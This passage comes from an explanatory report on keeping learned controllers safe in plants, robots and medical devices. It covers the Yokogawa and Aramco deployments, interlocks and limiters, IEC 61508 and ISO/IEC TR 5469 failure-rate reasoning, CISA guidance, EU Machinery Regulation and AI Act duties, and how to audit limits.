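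To avoid wear, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore used fixed rules instead of the model to decide how many chillers to run. The trials were too short to test each safeguard separately, so the team could not measure how much each one increased energy use.

### Two valves on a distillation column

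The Japanese automation company Yokogawa went further and let a learned controller set valves directly. In January and February 2022, the controller ran part of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, for 35 days at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR. It had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level, meet product standards and use as much waste heat as possible (Yokogawa, 2022). The controller took over two key valves that operators had been adjusting by hand because changes in the weather upset the column, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

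Setting a valve directly gives a model more authority than setting a target. If BCOOLER stopped sending commands, the chillers' own controllers could keep the water at the last target temperature, but a liquid level can drift when the weather changes if the valve stays where the model left it.

The plant's owner chose this column because conventional control didn't work well there. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials (JSR's synthetic rubber business until April 2022), spoke about the project at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* quotes him as saying that the company did not want to replace conventional controllers "where they already work well". This leaves the model more room to improve on existing practice, but the two valves have no trusted automatic controller, so the fallback is an operator who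 moves them by hand.

Before the test, the companies trained the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design information. They checked it against past operating data, including how it would have responded to problems. They then gave it live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. The companies connected it to the real plant only after these checks. Operator approval was therefore a temporary test here rather than a permanent limit, so the burden of obtaining it ended when direct control began.

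### Interlocks that work without the model

The companies kept the plant's existing interlocks, mechanisms that block an action or shut equipment down when conditions are unsafe. The plant's control system also works with separate emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. Unlike the safety filters on robots, these systems don't adjust the model's commands.

In a hypothetical column, the liquid level should stay between 30% and 70%, and an interlock stops the inflow at 90%. A faulty model raises the level from 50% by one percentage point a minute. The level passes 70% after 20 minutes, when the product may start to fall below standard, and the interlock acts after 40. The interlock prevents flooding, but it also halts production, and by then the column may have made poor product for 20 minutes. An alarm at 70% would give an operator 20 minutes to take over before the interlock acts.

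An interlock costs very little when the model is right, because a well-run plant stays far from the point where it acts. But it needs its own sensor. If the model and the interlock share a level sensor that sticks at 50%, the column can flood without either responding. (Standards also assign such functions a required level of reliability, which the next section explains.)

The companies report that the 35-day test needed essentially no human intervention and that all the product met its standards. Yokogawa (2023) describes nearly a year of operation and the plant's decision to adopt the controller officially. The company claims that the controller cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. The same model remained in use after the plant was modified, and outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C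 over the year.

All these results come from the companies, which did not alternate between the model and manual control the way Luo and colleagues alternated between their two controllers. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the results of manual adjustment depended on the operator's skill, so the baseline may also have varied. The companies' announcements don't report how often an interlock acted. A year without incident is good evidence for the model, but it doesn't test whether the safeguards would work if the model performed badly.

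### Several controllers at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of these controllers were working at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They run the removal of acid gases, such as toxic hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction, with each phase extending the controllers to more of the process. As in Japan, Yokogawa trained them on a simulator and connected them through the plant's control system, so that the system's existing safety functions would still apply.

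Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. These are also company figures, and Yokogawa announced them while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

A plant with several learned controllers needs limits on what they share as well as on each one. For example, if two controllers may each increase steam use by 5%, but the boilers have only 8% to spare, both can stay within their own limits and together exceed the supply. Introducing the controllers in phases helps, because operators can watch how each new one affects the others.

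### Government guidance on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2025), covers AI in computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

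The guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. When a system only gives advice, staff can review its recommendations through the plant's normal change-approval procedure. Where AI actively updates the control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. This can take far less work than approving every command. If 2% of 288 daily commands crossed a threshold, an operator would review about six.

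Google's and Yokogawa's systems seem to have more independence than CISA and its partners advise, although people supervise both. The systems more closely fit the advice on fallback, which is to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that determine when to do so. CISA and its partners also warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. This matters most where manual control is the fallback, as it is for the distillation column. Running the valves themselves for one eight-hour shift a month would keep operators in practice and forgo only about 1% of the model's savings.

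The guidance is weaker on separate safety systems. It warns that attackers could manipulate AI to bypass safety measures and says owners should add AI failures to their safety procedures, but it doesn't explicitly require safety systems that are independent of the AI. An owner could follow it and still run the model and its safety check on one computer, which NASA avoided on the F-15.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems permanent access to that network. A cloud-based controller such as Google's has to send commands back in, so the local check becomes more important. It limits what an intruder who took over the cloud software could make the equipment do.

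The guidance is firmest on large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such systems. Its reasons are that they are unreliable and can invent information. It describes language models as typically used in business systems, away from the equipment, and predictive models as typically used closer to it. The wording doesn't rule out using a language model to propose a setting if something else decides whether the setting is safe.

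The guidance gives owners few detailed technical requirements. It says that current international standards for AI mostly suit ordinary office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants require.

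## How standards decide what a learned component may control

Most safety standards for industrial plants, cars and aircraft assume that engineers wrote the control software rule by rule. The standards set a required reliability for each function that prevents harm, and the designer has to show that some component meets it. This is very hard to show for a learned model and much easier for a simple limiter, the part that enforces a limit on the model.

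### From a hazard to a required failure rate

IEC 61508, which dates from about 1998, covers electronic safety systems in any industry. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles, according to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021). DO-178C, for airborne software, also uses levels of risk.

1. Engineers list the hazards, meaning the ways in which the equipment could hurt someone.
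2. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how often people are exposed to it.
3. From the rating, they set the highest tolerable failure rate for the function that prevents the harm.
4. They divide that rate among the components that perform the function.

Suppose a driverless robot carries pallets through a warehouse, and a learned model chooses its route and speed from camera images. The worst hazard is running over a worker, and the company tolerates at most one such failure in ten million operating hours. To prevent it, a scanner detects people, a limiter compares the robot's speed with the free distance ahead, and the brakes stop the robot. All three have to work, so their failure rates add up. The engineers could allow 40 failures in a billion hours for the scanner, 10 for the limiter and 50 for the brakes, for a total of 100, the most the target permits.

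Everything after the second step depends on the severity rating, so a rating that is too low, like Boeing's for MCAS, weakens every later requirement.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unchanged reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on using AI in safety systems. It repeats the order of preference in IEC 61508, under which designers first make the design safe in itself, then add protective devices, and finally inform users of the remaining risk. Limiters are protective devices, so a designer should first check whether a less powerful actuator would do the job. A robot with a motor too weak to hurt anyone may need no limiter.

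### How many hours of testing a failure rate needs

If a system fails dangerously *r* times an hour on average, the chance of no dangerous failure in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, this chance must be at most 5%, so *rT* must be at least 3.0. The system must therefore run for at least 3/*r* hours without a dangerous failure.

The table applies this to the four levels in IEC 61508, for functions that work continuously or often.

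| Level | Dangerous failures, fewer than one in | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

The warehouse robot's target is at level 3. A thousand robots running day and night without a failure would need almost three and a half years, or about 30 million hours in total, to show that they meet it. A single failure would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. The result also applies only to the version tested, so a retrained model may have to repeat the test from the start.

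Testing only the dangerous situations takes less time. TR 5469 suggests making rare but serious events more common in the test data. If a worker steps in front of the robot once in 1,000 hours, the model may fail in at most one such encounter in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure. But these tests cover only the dangers the engineers thought of. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) points out that nobody knows the exact mix of situations a complex system will meet, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. He concludes that tests of the whole system will typically not be enough, and that designers also need evidence about what causes the model's errors and how well other parts of the system catch them.

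The pattern of errors matters as well as their number, and Burton suggests limiting how many may occur in a row. Suppose the robot hits a worker only if its model misses the worker in five successive images, and the model misses the worker in 1% of images. If the errors were independent, the probability of five misses in a row would be one in ten billion. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, perhaps because the worker's clothes match the wall, the probability is about one in 150.

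A simple limiter avoids most of these problems. A clamp on a 16-bit command has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all in under a second. A rate cap also depends on the previous command, which makes 4.3 billion combinations, and testing them at a million a second takes 72 minutes. A running budget depends on hours of past commands, which have too many combinations to test, so the GlucOS group wrote formal proofs instead.

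Tests and proofs of this kind cover the limiter's logic. The chip that runs it can still fail, but engineers can estimate how often from records of similar parts. For software, standards mainly require development methods that become stricter as the risk rises. DO-178C, for example, requires tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision. Such methods suit a short program but not a learned model.

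### When a limiter can carry the requirement

A safety requirement can be assigned to the limiter instead of the model only if the limiter meets two conditions. It must be independent of the model, so that a fault in the model can't disable it. It must also be sufficient, meaning that the plant stays safe even if the model outputs the worst value at every step. The cap on each MCAS command would have passed a test with one bad command, but it was not sufficient because repeated commands added up.

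If both conditions hold, the calculation does not depend on the model's own failure rate. Counting a good model's low failure rate would barely relax the requirement on the limiter if the limiter can break without anyone noticing. If the robot's model issues a dangerous command only once in 1,000 hours, a limiter that misses one such command in 10,000 is still not good enough. Once the limiter breaks unnoticed, the next dangerous command gets through, on average within 1,000 hours. Collisions then occur nearly as often as the limiter breaks, so it still has to last ten million hours between failures.

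If the limiter is checked daily, it can fail as often as once every 120,000 hours and the robot will still meet its target. However, the calculation then depends on how the model has behaved so far, and a retrained or tampered model may behave much worse.

A shared sensor can invalidate the argument even when the limiter's code is perfect. Suppose the designers save money by connecting the limiter to the model's camera instead of a separate scanner. Once in 100,000 hours, the camera freezes undetected on an image of an empty aisle. The limiter then fails at least 100 times as often as the target allows. The frozen image also makes the model keep driving, so one fault causes the dangerous command and disables the check on it. With a separate scanner, the model might still drive on, but the limiter would stop the robot.

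Adding a second sensor of the same kind helps less when a single cause can make both fail. Suppose the limiter has two scanners that each fail unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, and it stops the robot whenever they disagree. Two separate failures in the same second are too unlikely to matter much. But if 1% of failures affect both scanners at once, for example because dust covers them, the limiter fails once in ten million hours, which is the entire failure rate the target allows. TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different types of sensor, hardware and training data, and separate development teams.

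A fixed cap on the command, such as openpilot's basic cap on steering torque, is the easiest limit to keep independent because it needs no sensor.

The monitor may be a learned program, but TR 5469 then expects the designer to justify the monitor's independence from the main model. TR 5469 also warns that a human supervisor can add risk. For example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice might take over from an automated car because the car seems to be driving too cautiously.

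### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into six levels, based on how the AI affects a safety function. The table gives an example of each level for the warehouse robot.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network detects workers and applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A program diagnoses worn brakes |
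| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning program calculates the limiter's table of safe speeds |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A program helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A driving model determines how often the limiter must act |
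| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A stock-counting model runs on a separate computer |

The scheme also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose parameters they set by hand. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep neural networks usually belong to Class II or III.

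According to TR 5469, there was no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning during operation, as NASA's network did in the F-15.

It therefore matters whether a learned controller behind a limiter belongs to level C or D. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as a driving model does. But if the limiter can keep everyone safe even when it acts at every step, how often the model triggers it makes no difference, and a designer could argue for level D, which requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". A limiter built to handle only occasional errors would leave the model at level C.

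### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires independent assessment of safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. The same requirement covers machines with such systems built in, according to a copy of the summary on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

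It is unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if it stops learning before the machine is sold. Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, argues that it does, because its behaviour evolved during training. This is only one commentator's reading, and the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that it does not. Many learned models do not change after release, so the answer determines how many products need independent assessment. A hand-written limiter is not self-evolving on either reading.

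The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in products that need independent assessment under certain EU product laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, revised the definition of a safety component. The revised definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger any of these. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

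Under this wording, how the law treats a model could depend on how well the limiter works. The robot's driving model is designed to move pallets efficiently. If the limiter keeps workers safe whatever the model outputs, the manufacturer can argue that a model failure endangers nobody and that the model is therefore not a safety component. If the limiter is inadequate, the model is a safety component whatever its purpose. This is an inference from the text, which authorities may interpret differently.

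Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For safety components in products, these duties apply from 2 August 2028. The exclusion for convenience and performance applies from the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

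The duties will apply directly to products such as lifts and medical devices, including insulin-dosing systems. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, also by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this change because workers can die when AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP, which follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

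Until then, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows them meets the requirements they cover. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that none yet existed for AI under the regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act.

Aviation keeps its own rules and authorities. Under the 2026 amendments to the EU's civil aviation law, reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components in aviation. This binds the Commission but doesn't by itself create a new duty for aircraft manufacturers.

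Like the FDA's rule for insulin-dosing programs, and unlike the UN's steering regulations, the AI Act does not set a size for any limit.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. ISO/IEC registered the first part, *Requirements*, as a project in May 2024. BSI, the British standards body, describes the successor's scope as unchanged. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a draft in spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC project record. A technical specification is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but it gives a customer or assessor definite requirements to check.

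In aviation, ASTM F3269, the standard behind the taxiing demonstration, is also voluntary. Tambon and colleagues mention early guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, on "Level 1" machine learning, which assists a person. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists two related projects under way in November 2022. The engineering society SAE was working on AS6983, a standard for developing and approving aircraft products that use AI, and EUROCAE's working group 114 was preparing technical standards for the same purpose. Such documents normally matter to a manufacturer once a regulator accepts them as a way to meet its rules, so a developer should check the current status of each with the regulator.

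### Auditing a limit

An auditor can begin by disconnecting the model and sending the limiter the most harmful commands possible, at every stage of operation and for as long as the system would let them continue. comma.ai's injection testing and NASA's simulated hardovers are published examples. TR 5469 also mentions injecting faults into a network's individual weights. That test shows how the model reacts to damaged hardware, but it can't replace the first test because it may never produce the worst command.

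The auditor then tries several widths of the limit and records the benefit and the worst harm for each. Li and colleagues similarly tested several fixed trust parameters at each level of forecast error. TR 5469 warns that an overly simple limit can make a learned component merely imitate the limiter, which cancels the component's benefit.

The GlucOS papers report only one budget size, so the next table extends the earlier rough calculation to others. It uses the same example user, with a starting glucose level of 120 mg/dl. The pump again delivers the whole budget at once, then withholds background insulin for as many hours as the budget covers.

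| Budget | Early insulin for a 6-unit meal | Lowest glucose if insulin acts over 6 hours | Lowest glucose if insulin acts over 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 unit | 116 mg/dl | 112 mg/dl |
| 2 hours | 2 units | 103 mg/dl | 87 mg/dl |
| 3 hours | 3 units | 82 mg/dl | 45 mg/dl |
| 4 hours | 4 units | 53 mg/dl | below zero |

The benefit grows in proportion to the budget, but the largest fall grows with the square of the budget, up to the time over which insulin acts. Doubling the budget from one hour to two therefore quadruples the fall. A test of a single width can't show this difference in growth. With fast insulin, two hours would be safer than three for this user.

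After the sweep, the auditor searches for command sequences that cause harm while staying within the limit. The largest constant command isn't always the worst. Suppose a steady command at the limit moves a crane's load 0.2 m off its path. If the load has little damping (5% of the amount that would stop it swinging), a command that varies smoothly between the same limits in time with the swing can build up a movement of 2 m. An optimisation program can look for such sequences in a simulator by trying permitted commands and keeping the most harmful. The rolling oscillation in NASA's F-15 flights is a real example of this.

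The limiter's code is conventional software, so existing standards such as IEC 61508 apply to it. The GlucOS proofs are a published example of verifying such code. Because those proofs have gaps, an auditor should also confirm that the proven version matches the installed one, that the settings and recorded totals are right, and that nothing can change a command between the limiter and the actuator.

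Once the system is in use, the auditor reviews the record of interventions. TR 5469 recommends using an approved system's incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety and feeding reported incidents back into the tests. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logs and monitoring after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. GlucOS recorded which of its two controllers issued the commands that reached the pump.

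If the limiter has not acted in 3,000 hours, the formula for test hours gives 95% confidence only that it acts less than once in 1,000 hours. The lack of interventions may also mean that the limiter has broken, so staff should trigger it deliberately from time to time.

Any change to the plant, the model or the limit calls for a new audit, though not always a complete one. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new duties start, until their design changes significantly.

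| Change | Parts of the audit to repeat |
|---|---|
| Plant, such as weaker brakes or faster insulin | Worst-output test, sweep and search |
| Model, such as retraining | Benefit measurements in the sweep, and the log review |
| Limit | Everything, including the proof if the code has changed |

A retrained model needs less work only if the limiter is independent of it and the new model sends commands in the same form and at the same rate. If a new heating model issues commands twice as often, a cap of 2 degrees a step lets the setting rise twice as fast, even though the limiter is unchanged.
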